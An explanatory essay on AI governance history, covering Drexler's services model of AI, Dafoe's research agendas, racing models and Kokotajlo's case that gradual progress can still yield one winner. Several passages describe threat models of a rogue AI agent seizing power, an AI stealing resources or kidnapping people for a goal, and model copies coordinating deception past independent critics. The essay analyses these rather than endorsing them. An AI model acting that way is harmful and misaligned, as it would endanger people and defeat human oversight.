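Drexler also separated two things that people usually mean by intelligence: the ability to learn quickly, as in a bright child, and the ability to already do something well, as in an expert. In people the two come together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that no longer learns. The development process can therefore have the ability to acquire new skills even if no product does. A collection of limited systems could amount to general intelligence because it includes the service of developing new services. If no existing service can do a task, the collection can produce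 one that does. Drexler wrote that the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Building a model as a chain of services

Suppose that a shipping company wants a model that reads handwritten customs forms. Put in order, the development tasks that Drexler lists would look roughly like this:

1. A conversational service asks the company which languages it needs, how many errors it can tolerate, and what should happen to an illegible form.
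2. Another service turns the answers into a technical specification.
3. A design service searches a library of components that have worked on similar problems, and proposes several candidate models.
4. Training services build and tune the candidates.
5. Testing services score the candidates on forms that none of them has seen, while independently developed critics look for inputs that break them.
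6. A model that predicts what people will object to warns that one candidate stores personal data.
7. The company's staff compare the remaining options and choose one.
8. After release, a monitoring service collects errors from all the company's offices, and the development services use them to build the next version.

Each service completes its task and returns the result. None is assigned to improve itself or to bring about some state of the world. The company receives a stable product that can read forms but cannot build AI.

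Suppose the client is an AI laboratory that orders a better design service. The chain works as before, except that its product replaces the service at step 3. Any later order then benefits from the improvement. If the laboratory does the same for training and testing, the whole chain gets better at making replacements for its own services. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from a machine that rewrites itself.

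Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate and speed up all human tasks, and the remaining tasks in AI research are human tasks, then AI can eventually automate and speed up AI research. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, and its conclusion gives no dates. He cited programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs, training algorithms and settings as evidence that the process had begun. People still had to define what each program searched through, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought partial automation mattered, since testing human ideas faster speeds up the work of automating the next task.

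Drexler saw no obvious limit to how much progress an hour of human work could yield. If tools take over 90% of the human work in a project, each remaining hour yields ten times as much progress, and at 99% it yields a hundred times as much. The project might still not finish much sooner, because it has to wait for the work people still do. He argued that people can stay out of the fastest part of the process. Research into better algorithms does not directly affect the outside world and needs little supervision, so people can concentrate on applications, where finding out what the customer wants is already part of the job.

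Bostrom's equation for the intelligence explosion fits Drexler's model if the growing effort comes from the whole stock of tools, rather than from the single self-improving system to which Bostrom attributed it. Growth could be just as fast as in Bostrom's version.

### Why an all-purpose agent adds little

In the standard story of a runaway AI, a system becomes very good at improving AI before it acquires the skills in strategy and persuasion that it needs to seize power. Drexler noticed that its developers would therefore have, for a while, a system that was excellent at building AI but not yet dangerous. They could use it to upgrade their ordinary development tools, then use those tools to produce any particular ability that the future agent might have offered. He saw no practical reason to confine AI improvement to one autonomous system.

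Drexler thought that combining the services into a single agent would be harder than keeping them separate, because the agent would need all of their functions, plus tight integration and autonomy. Its owners could not test the parts separately or have independently built systems criticise its proposals. Drexler argued that treating the system as a unified agent only hides its complexity, though many safety researchers had started from that model because it seemed simpler.

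Drexler used cancer research to test whether the approach could handle a very broad task. An earlier paper had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that biomedical research is divided among different specialists, who propose experiments, run them, model cells, manage budgets and treat patients, while reviewers and regulators can refuse permission. AI systems could take over many of these roles without any of them being told to cure cancer.

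Drexler accepted that dangerous agents were possible. A collection of services that could build anything could also build such an agent, and more easily than people can now. Since so many people want artificial general intelligence, he thought it "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. But he argued that powerful services will probably come first, or at least could, and that they reduce the practical reasons to build anything riskier.

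### A rogue agent among comparable systems

The order matters because, in Bostrom's scenario, no other system can match the first superintelligent agent. Bostrom defined a "superpower" as a skill, such as hacking or strategy, at which an agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler proposed the word "supercapability" for skill that is enormous by today's standards. An agent could be a far better hacker than any human and still achieve little against defenders with systems as good as its own.

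Comparable systems are not enough unless someone has prepared them for defence. Drexler's plan starts with a design contest between simulated attackers and defenders. The simulations favour the attackers' methods, but the defenders receive far greater resources. The winning defences go into use before any dangerous agent exists. Surveillance then tracks how much physical harm an untrusted actor could do, and security services step in when necessary. Drexler called this an abstract sketch and set aside the question of how rival governments would agree to it.

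How Drexler would stop a rogue agent strongly affects whether his world would be multipolar. Security services that could watch every untrusted actor and stop any of them would come close to a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Drexler wanted these services to be impartial and to interfere as little as possible, and he left room for several legal systems to coexist. But his fullest proposal for stopping such an agent relies on something like a common authority, and not only on many powers keeping one another in check.

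Drexler was not very worried that competition would force people to hand over control. He accepted that this would happen in tactical matters such as missile defence and high-speed trading, where anyone who waits for a human loses. Strategy is slower. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very rapid counterstrike. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a leader several excellent options, and choosing from a list takes little time. Drexler therefore expected senior officials to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removed them. This assumes that sudden events requiring a completely new strategy will stay rare, which is harder to believe if research everywhere runs at machine speed.

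Drexler was more worried about competition in the market for advice. If developers succeed by attracting users, they have a reason to build systems that give appealing but harmful advice, much as some publishers profit from false stories that spread well. Having more developers would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

### Many systems need not mean many owners

The CAIS model replaces one machine with many. It is easy to conclude that it also replaces one powerful actor with many, but the number of systems and the number of owners can vary separately:

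| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **One general agent** | Bostrom's lone project | copies of one agent, licensed to many buyers |
| **Many services** | one company or state that runs the whole collection | rival firms that sell services to each other and the public |

In the title of a section about one page long, Drexler wrote that automated AI research is "compatible with both strong and weak centralization". AI research was then spread across many companies and universities, and he thought it could stay that way. But he also wrote that if progress accelerated steeply and depended on tools that a developer kept to itself, wide gaps could open between groups and leave one leader with most of the capability. Elsewhere he accepted that such a gap between first and second place could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

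This is very close to the plan of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm, which Hanson had doubted could work. Drexler gave no probability either way.

Some of his other remarks sound more like a prediction of many actors. He expected the capacity for AI research to be "distributed widely", and found it hard to imagine more AI capability inside one box than in the world outside. In his afterword he described advanced services as part of "a competitive world context". But the box is a single AI system, and one company could own and run ten thousand services that each held only a tiny share of the world's capability.

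Under part of the model, large owners have an advantage. Drexler explained that a fleet of N self-driving cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car, and that some costs per car fall to 1/N because the whole fleet shares them. He was explaining why AI systems would not learn as separate individuals, the way people do, but the same arithmetic applies to companies. A firm with a million cars on the road gathers as much experience in one month as a firm with 100,000 cars gathers in ten.

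To compare a computer with a brain, Drexler divided the share of the brain that a task uses by the share of the computer that a similar task uses. Translating one sentence per second took about a ten-thousandth of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a person uses about 1% of the brain for the comparable part of the work, the machine has the capacity of 0.01 ÷ 0.0001, or 100 brains. His estimates for different tasks ranged from about 10 to 1,000 brains. They depend on guesses about the brain, but if they are even roughly right, hardware is cheap enough that many people could afford to run very capable systems. Drexler thought, however, that only developers with large-scale computing would stay competitive in building them.

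Independent critics, one of Drexler's safety measures, can catch a service that gives deceptive advice, but they can't protect against an owner who controls all the services and the critics. Drexler said in his preface that his model makes the question of what AI systems might choose to do look more manageable, and so draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. He treated the degree of centralisation as something policy could influence. A central developer might be easier to control, while dividing complementary abilities among several organisations could make them depend on each other and reveal more about their work.

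Readers of the shorter versions would have missed most of this. Few people would read the 210 pages of *Reframing Superintelligence*, so Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a summary with the same title. He concentrated on the early chapters, which he thought mattered more for understanding the core model, and gave less attention to those on strategy. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he skipped sections 26 to 37, which include his plan for defence against a rogue agent and his page on centralisation.

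Governance researchers knew the work. Drexler thanked Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, among others, for ideas and criticism, and Dafoe later drew on CAIS for what he called an "ecology" perspective. The acknowledgements show that these researchers were in contact with Drexler, but not that he led them to expect many developers.

### Would agents win anyway?

Drexler's case against agents assumes that customers want particular results. Some customers just want more money, and would buy a system that pursued it indefinitely with hardly any supervision. Drexler himself named money-maximising agents as an especially difficult problem. Before the CAIS report appeared, the essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that agents would beat passive tools even at the tools' own tasks. An agent does not have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can decide which data to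 collect and which calculations to run.

Drexler's model partly answers this objection because it allows for agents as products. An agent that spends a week arranging freight and then stops is a service, however much freedom it has during the week. Drexler also thought human guidance adds to a product's value, since it is how customers get what they want. This answer is good for jobs with a clear end but weak for buyers who want the system never to stop. Drexler offered no economic reason why such buyers would be rare.

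Foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, fit Drexler's account less well. Drexler had expected different services to come from substantially different systems, and wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 a month after the CAIS report came out. Four years later, a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

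A critic writing in 2023 used invented prices to show why this matters. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies would start with the most profitable tasks and move slowly through the rest. If instead a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all one hundred cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies would then automate very little until someone had paid for the general model, after which they would automate many tasks at once.

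Real models have become more general step by step, so the change need not be as abrupt as in the example. The critic thought that a model that can automate almost everything might need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. At the low end of that range, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, with no complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling.

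In the example, only a few firms can afford the first $999 billion, and a firm whose model is far behind will attract almost no customers. Thousands of specialised services could therefore depend on a handful of companies. This is compatible with CAIS, though a reader might imagine a much more open market. A fault in one general model could also spread to every service built on it, including the services meant to find faults in the others. The critic thought this concentration had a partial benefit, because a few large developers are easier to control than many small ones.

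### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still described AI development quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He no longer expected specialised services to need specialised technology. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers could give a general model a narrow job through further training or written instructions. They had good reasons to do so, since specialised versions are often cheaper and more reliable.

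Drexler conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that combining every ability in one system would make it much more complicated, but he later said that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. He also worried that a model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of character, including one that wants to take over the world. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a unified agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of focused systems, and he expected the main threat to be people who use AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

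On independent checks, Drexler replied that developers can use training and instructions to make copies of a model differ, and need not let them communicate or remember earlier exchanges. These measures would make it harder for the copies to coordinate a deception, but would do less about errors they all inherited from the same training data, since those require no coordination.

### General ability spread across many agents

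In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a version of the many-systems picture for a time when AI agents could already use tools and communicate with each other. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed that most safety research tries to protect people from a single system because it assumes that general intelligence will eventually appear in one. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills and coordinate their work, even though none is generally intelligent alone.

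In both models, general ability belongs to a collection of systems. Drexler mostly described components that developers deliberately assemble and test, and he treated unplanned behaviour by the whole collection as a possibility that needed further study. Tomašev and colleagues focused on that possibility and proposed confining agents to virtual economies that are partly or completely closed off, with transaction rules, auditable records, a reputation system, and human oversight.

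These closed economies would have to be built on purpose. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how freely they exchange with the human economy. It describes the default as unplanned and completely open, with AI agents taking part in the existing economy. Shared technical standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, already make it easier for agents to work with each other and with outside tools. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adds that certifying each agent separately may miss an ability that exists only in the network of agents, and proposes monitoring the network for it.

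The general-purpose agents that companies sell in 2026 only partly fit Drexler's expectations. He was right that powerful AI would reach the public as services, that developers would run many copies of each system, and that AI tools would gradually take over research tasks while people continued to set the direction. None of this required building a self-transforming agent first. He was wrong to expect a different system for each kind of work, since a typical commercial agent combines one general model with a set of tools and takes on whatever the customer asks. His claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" has held up worst. He was referring to agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and most products still receive a task and stop when it is done. But customers want systems that can handle long and vaguely defined jobs, and the limits of a task provide less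 protection when the task is vague.

The patchwork hypothesis doesn't specify who would own the resulting system. One company could run the whole patchwork on its own servers, which would give it the same lead as building a single general agent. If the agents belonged to many firms, general intelligence could arrive without any one developer having built it. A rule that applied only to the makers of the most capable individual model might then not cover it.

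## The governance research agendas of 2018 and 2020

If the arguments for slow takeoff or AI services led governance researchers to expect many developers, Allan Dafoe's work is a good place to look for the effect. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale who studied war between great powers. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalled telling friends not to worry about AI yet, because machines still played Go worse than people. That changed with DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, and he contacted Bostrom. He later directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he published a research agenda for the field in August 2018. He published an essay on the field's priorities in September 2020.

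Dafoe cited Christiano and Grace in the agenda, and Drexler in both texts. The citations show that he knew their work, but we would also need to know what he thought before he read it to show that it influenced him.

### Several competitors in 2017

Dafoe opened a talk about AI at the 2017 EA Global conference in Boston with the history of war. He pointed out that small civil wars are the most common kind but the two world wars caused most of the deaths, so a researcher who studied only the common kind would miss most of the harm. He then described a race to build advanced AI, both between American companies and between countries. He mentioned a conjecture that making an AI system do what its makers want may not be very hard if they have time to test the finished system, but is almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends partly on how close the next competitor is.

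He nevertheless seemed to picture a single organisation at the end of the race. His list of hard questions included which voting rules to use for the organisation that would decide how to test and deploy superintelligence. He said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were already asking this about the superintelligence they hoped to build.

In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of undated slides whose latest dated material is from 2017, Dafoe treated it as an open question whether one power or several would remain. He listed "Unipolar versus multipolar outcomes" as a research project, alongside ways to make a race less dangerous. He also put a question mark after "Rapid & Broad Progress".

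Wiblin and Harris published their interview with Dafoe in May 2018, but they probably recorded it before Christiano's and Grace's posts of February 2018, because Dafoe refers to current technology as "2017 AI". Dafoe expected a few companies to dominate because an AI service costs a great deal to develop but almost nothing to supply to one more customer, and each customer provides data that improves the service and attracts more customers. He said Google, Facebook and Amazon were already very hard to challenge in their main businesses. He thought governments might respond by building up national champions, as they had done with oil companies and aircraft makers, and that China had already done so by keeping American firms out.

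This argument does not depend on takeoff speed. It also gives less reason to expect comparable developers than the word "oligopoly" suggests. Google, Facebook and Amazon each came close to a monopoly in a different market, so their success is a reason to expect several powerful companies, but not several with equally good versions of the same system.

In the same interview, Dafoe gave several reasons why progress might be surprisingly fast. One came from the Atari game Frostbite, which programs played so badly from 2013 to mid-2015 that extending the trend would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. New programs reached that level by the end of 2015. He also pointed out that training a system took millions of times more computing power than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first artificial general intelligence might be able to run ten million copies on the same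 hardware. Although Dafoe was already thinking about several competitors, he still took seriously the kind of progress that could let one of them win.

### Gradual progress in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe opens the agenda by asking the reader to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading AI lab concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These might include cyber operations, persuasion and perhaps AI research. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, or how several small advances might combine into something transformative. Dafoe defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario, along with all the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Progress comes in stages in the scenario, but it describes only one lab.

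His first research question is whether progress will be rapid and broad, because the answer affects what else is worth studying. If most of the important capabilities arrived in one explosive moment, he writes, much of the proposed work on "sequences and kinds of AI" would be unproductive. For example, he wants to know whether AI that gives wise advice will come before AI that can carry out a decisive cyberattack, but the question would be pointless if both arrived on the same day. The warning doesn't apply to the rest of the agenda, such as research on races and international agreements, which could still matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

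Dafoe gave the reasons to expect rapid progress much more space than the reasons to doubt it. One of them concerns inputs that are useless without each other. Suppose that progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and is only as great as the scarcest of the three:

progress = min(algorithms, data, computing power)

If data and computing power are both at 1 and algorithms are at 0, progress is 0. When algorithms reach 1, progress jumps to 1, although the other two inputs have not changed. Dafoe called such a store of unused inputs an *overhang*. He also listed other possible causes of sudden progress: AI that speeds up AI research, a very large rise in investment, and an ability that might turn out to underlie many different tasks.

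Dafoe cited Hanson, Christiano, AI Impacts and Grace, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for the case against "(spatially local)" rapid progress, and added that most mainstream opinion implicitly agreed with them. The words in brackets matter because Hanson had rejected only a local explosion, not fast growth in general. Dafoe wrote that technological progress tends to be gradual, uneven and spread over many places. If this remained true of AI, he concluded, some transformative capabilities would arrive long before others. This conclusion was about the order of capabilities, not about how many developers would have them.

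The agenda therefore required only that gradual progress be plausible. Research on the order in which capabilities will arrive is worth doing even if there is only a moderate chance that they will arrive one after another. Dafoe didn't have to believe that progress would be gradual, let alone that it would leave many developers with similar capabilities.

Elsewhere in the agenda, he left the question open. He used Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, and thought that one might be more likely if new technology favoured attackers or rewarded whoever moved first. He expected technology that favours defenders to make a multipolar world more stable. He also suggested that if close races are more dangerous than races with a clear leader, it would arguably be better for the leader to stop its capabilities from spreading. This would widen the gap between developers, so it would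 be an odd suggestion if he assumed that having many comparable developers was either inevitable or safest.

Dafoe's options for international control cover the same range. An international agency could set safety standards for any number of developers. Dafoe considered this almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A stronger body could check compliance and authorise governments to punish violations, or have enough power to enforce the rules itself. In the strongest version, modelled on 1940s plans for an Atomic Development Authority, a global body would control the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, deliberately reducing the number of developers to one. Dafoe thought that a multipolar world might be able to cooperate well enough to stay safe, but that safety might instead require concentrated power. He also planned to discuss what qualities a "candidate world hegemon" should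 have.

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe cited Drexler's work only in a footnote, which referred to unfinished documents on building AI services instead of general agents. He listed this approach, along with confining a system in a sealed environment, as a way to limit what an AI system can do. At least in 2018, he treated services as a possible safety measure and did not use them to predict who would own advanced AI.

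### A race with one winner

The racing model Dafoe cited in the agenda is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much they mind losing.

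Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, but losing is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival will cut its precautions and overtake. The leader can prevent this by choosing 0.4. The rival would now have to go below 0.2 to win, and it can get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing, so the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

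In general, the leader can adopt a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the teams are exactly equal, competition drives both to take no precautions, and disaster is certain.

The number of teams matters too, as does what they know. The next table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is still 0.5 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1:

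| | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows anyone's ability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Every team knows every team's ability | 42% | 61% |

If abilities are unknown, extra teams increase the danger because a team suffers for its carelessness only if it wins, and more rivals make it less likely to win. Extra teams also increase the danger when abilities are known, because the leader of a large field usually has a smaller lead over the next team. Information is dangerous because two well-matched teams may both stay cautious until they learn how close the race is, when each can see how small a cut in safety would put it ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described this result as surprising, since openness between competitors usually sounds reassuring.

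The effect of extra teams depends on how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. If abilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, four teams that knew nothing about each other would take full precautions, just as two would. Dafoe treated the real cost of safety as an open question. He wrote that preventing a catastrophe might take 1–10% of the cost of developing a system on an optimistic view, or more than 100% on a more pessimistic one. A developer with a small lead could easily bear the lower cost but not the higher one.

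He was also unsure that a narrow lead is always more dangerous. He called the claim plausible and important but asked whether it was robust, citing a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result depends on their model's particular assumptions, and they had no actual AI race to compare it with.

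Any number of teams can enter this race, but the first to build a powerful AI wins, and the others never get to build theirs. Someone who accepts the model has good reason to want rules for every developer before the race ends, but no reason to expect competitors to keep the winner in check afterwards. The model, which Bostrom helped to write, is therefore fully compatible with his single-winner story. It fits a slow takeoff less well, because if companies release slightly better systems every few months, there may be no single finish line, and a company that loses one round can try again in the next.

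### Three ways to look at AI in 2020

In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe described three perspectives on advanced AI. The *superintelligence perspective* focuses on an AI agent vastly more capable than humans. Dafoe associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and found it most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff. Even this perspective involves many actors in one sense, since companies and countries might, he warned, see themselves as competing for a prize that only one could win. But it also raises the question of how the developer of a superintelligence should share control of it, which he compared to writing a constitution.

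The *ecology perspective* replaces one or a few dominant agents with a great variety of AI systems around the world. Some might be agents, and others might be more like services or corporations. Dafoe's two examples were Drexler's services model and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents push people out of the economy and compete until the agents themselves live at subsistence level, although no superintelligence takes over at any particular moment. Both examples concern the number and type of AI systems, but Dafoe did not say how many companies would build them.

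In the *general-purpose technology perspective*, AI is like steam power, electricity or computers. Even ordinary AI could lower workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper or weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts saw AI in roughly this way. He also thought AI might make world markets "more oligopolistic", so he saw a few dominant firms as possible even under the perspective furthest from Bostrom's story.

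He then explained how each perspective affects where people should direct their effort. Someone who worries mainly about a superintelligence that rapidly improves itself, especially one that arrives soon, should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it and help them develop good safety expertise and a good internal culture. Someone who favours the other two perspectives should spread their effort more widely. The risk might be just as high, but it would come from many more scenarios, and existing institutions would have more influence over the result. More people from social science and government would need to be involved.

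This passage comes close to saying that beliefs about takeoff should change what governance researchers work on. However, its advice doesn't match the number of developers as one might expect. The advice attached to the *superintelligence* perspective concerns the few companies at the front of AI development, so an advocate of rules for several leading developers could have got the idea from this older view. The advice attached to the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives extends well beyond those companies, to the armed forces, employers and governments that use AI.

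Dafoe said that the perspectives were compatible, and that even someone most afraid of superintelligence could use the general-purpose technology perspective to understand the world in which it might appear. Because he was so unsure which dangers would matter most, he wanted "a broad and diverse portfolio" of research. He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis, with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island. He had already recommended a portfolio in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, in reply to people who thought that transformative AI was many decades away. He argued that if you can't confidently rule out a large risk, you should put some effort into addressing it.

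Dafoe also argued for recruiting people. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written answers, such as the skills and contacts that researchers acquire. He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee some of the dangers. But the attempt to bring the weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have predicted, including the personalities of the negotiators. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for AI to fail for the same reason, and wanted experts who could adapt to whatever happened. People preparing for several futures have less reason to replace one standard picture with another.

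### Harm without a culprit

The ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives also drew attention to what Dafoe called *structural risk*. People usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system causes harm its developers could have prevented. In both cases, someone could have averted the harm by behaving better or being more careful. Dafoe illustrated what these categories leave out with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one person's malice or negligence.

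Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of undated slides, credited the work on structural risk to himself and Remco Zwetsloot, a colleague. The slides list eight sources of it:

- harms and benefits that are spread thinly over many people
- great uncertainty
- a problem that changes quickly
- achievements that nobody can reverse
- unclear responsibility
- technology that is widely available and has both civilian and military uses
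- highly technical subject matter
- incentives to compete

Only the last of these clearly requires competitors, and they need not be AI developers. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris an example involving nuclear weapons. Countries rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a surprise attack because an enemy can't easily find them. If AI could locate most of them from satellite images and undersea sensors, a country in a crisis might fear losing its weapons unless it used them first. Two nuclear powers could face this danger even if only one company developed AI and sold it to both.

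Another structural danger arises only if many actors keep competing over time. In both the agenda and the essay, Dafoe worried that competitors might gradually give up whatever they value to keep up with each other. A company in a race may sacrifice privacy or fairness as well as safety if these slow it down. Unlike the racing model, which ends when someone wins, this competition has no winner, and each competitor faces the same choice again and again. Dafoe called this *value erosion*, and warned that it could eventually favour countries, companies or AI systems with bad values that nobody could later change. He and others soon took up related problems in a research field called Cooperative AI.

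Dafoe had described most of the idea of structural risk before he used the term. In the 2018 agenda, which came out before Drexler's finished report, he wrote of "systemic risks" that can emerge when many agents compete and cooperate, and said that researchers had relatively neglected them. He gave the example that AI might increase the chance of accidental nuclear war by changing the military balance faster than governments could adapt.

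### What the order of dates can show

Publication dates can rule out some accounts of influence, though they can't prove any:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish their racing model |
| December 2016 | Drexler begins to share his documents on AI services |
| 2017 | Dafoe describes a race between companies and between countries in his Boston talk |
| July 2017 | Dafoe completes the first draft of his agenda |
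| February 2018 | Christiano and Grace publish their arguments for continuous progress |
| August 2018 | Dafoe publishes version 1.0 of the agenda |
| January 2019 | Drexler publishes his full report |
| September 2020 | Dafoe publishes his essay on priorities |

Dafoe was discussing races between companies in 2017 and drafted an agenda that July, so the posts of February 2018 cannot have prompted either. He must have added the citations to them in the six months between their publication and version 1.0. The posts may have made him more confident that gradual progress was plausible. But he also cited a post by Hanson from July 2014, so he could have found arguments against a local explosion well before he wrote the first draft.

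Dafoe could also have heard some of Grace's arguments in conversation before she published them. The two had worked together on a 2017 survey of AI researchers, and he thanked her in the agenda for comments, conversations and related work. He thanked Yudkowsky in the same list, however, so these conversations would have exposed him to both sides.

Drexler's influence is easier to see. In 2018 Dafoe cited Drexler's drafts in a footnote on safety, and in 2020 he used the finished report as one of two examples of the ecology perspective. This is fairly good evidence that Drexler helped Dafoe imagine advanced AI as something other than a single agent, but it is not evidence that Drexler convinced him there would be many developers, since Dafoe had already been discussing several competing companies and countries for three years.

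That expectation has simpler explanations. Several companies were visibly competing, and a scholar of international relations would naturally think about rival states. Dafoe had also been interested in competition before he worked on AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that his master's thesis included a case study of Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the outside world away until Commodore Perry arrived from the United States. He thought the case showed that military and economic competition limit how far any society can choose its own future.

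## The objection that gradual progress can still produce one winner

By 2019, some people were arguing that there would be many AI developers because progress would be gradual. That August, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased an opinion he had heard several times. In this view, a single project taking control was very unrealistic, because sudden jumps are rare and no project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Growth would be continuous, and trade and theft would spread it among many projects. The leader would always have slightly weaker rivals who could unite against it. Kokotajlo added that people who held this view often cited Christiano.

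This is good evidence that people were making the inference, though it is one person's paraphrase and includes no names. It doesn't show how many people held the view, or whether any of them worked on governance. Even in this short version, the inference depends on trade, theft and alliances as well as the rarity of jumps.

Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that progress would be gradual. He defined a soft takeoff using Christiano's remark that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At that pace, a century of industrial change would take between one and ten years. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, though it might choose not to use that advantage. For example, a project that had made its AI safe might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI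 projects.

### What a thirty-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He also said that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, meaning that a single iron-hulled steamship could have defeated all the older ships together. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got that far ahead of its contemporaries, so several great powers survived and kept each other in check.

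If progress were ten times faster, three years would bring as much change as 30 years used to. If it were a hundred times faster, that much change would take a little under four months. Kokotajlo thought technology projects quite often had leads of this length.

Commenters questioned the historical examples. One pointed out that the Germany of 1939 depended on fuel and steel that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have reorganised its economy within a year or two, but eventually granted that the commenter might be right. Another commenter said that a better battleship had brought only a modest advantage, because every country with enough shipyards switched to the new design and the arms race began again. The naval examples therefore show that ten years of progress could matter enormously, but they do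 not show that any country could stay ten years ahead.

The leader's size is another problem. The 30-year figure comes from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and people, and ruled it three years later. But he accepted that the lead a project needs must vary with its size, and that he should think more about how.

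### Keeping a lead without out-inventing everyone

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when the others together would be inventing more. In his simple model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Suppose everyone can use 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 50 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 40. The rivals have up to 360 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,040 ideas, while the leader can use 1,050. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the gap grows.

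He thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough, because people would still do most of the leaking and spying, and faster AI research would not make them ten or a hundred times faster at it. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and needed four more years to build a bomb. A project could also go without sales for a while. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses.

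Christiano replied that companies use each other's private innovations extensively, because they pay for them. In the example above, rivals who licensed everything to one another could use up to 1,360 ideas, and the project that kept its 50 secrets would fall behind. Kokotajlo believed that AI progress depended mostly on a few brilliant people talking to each other, but Christiano thought it depended mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software. A project has to buy these from the rest of the economy, and it can buy more if it sells something valuable.

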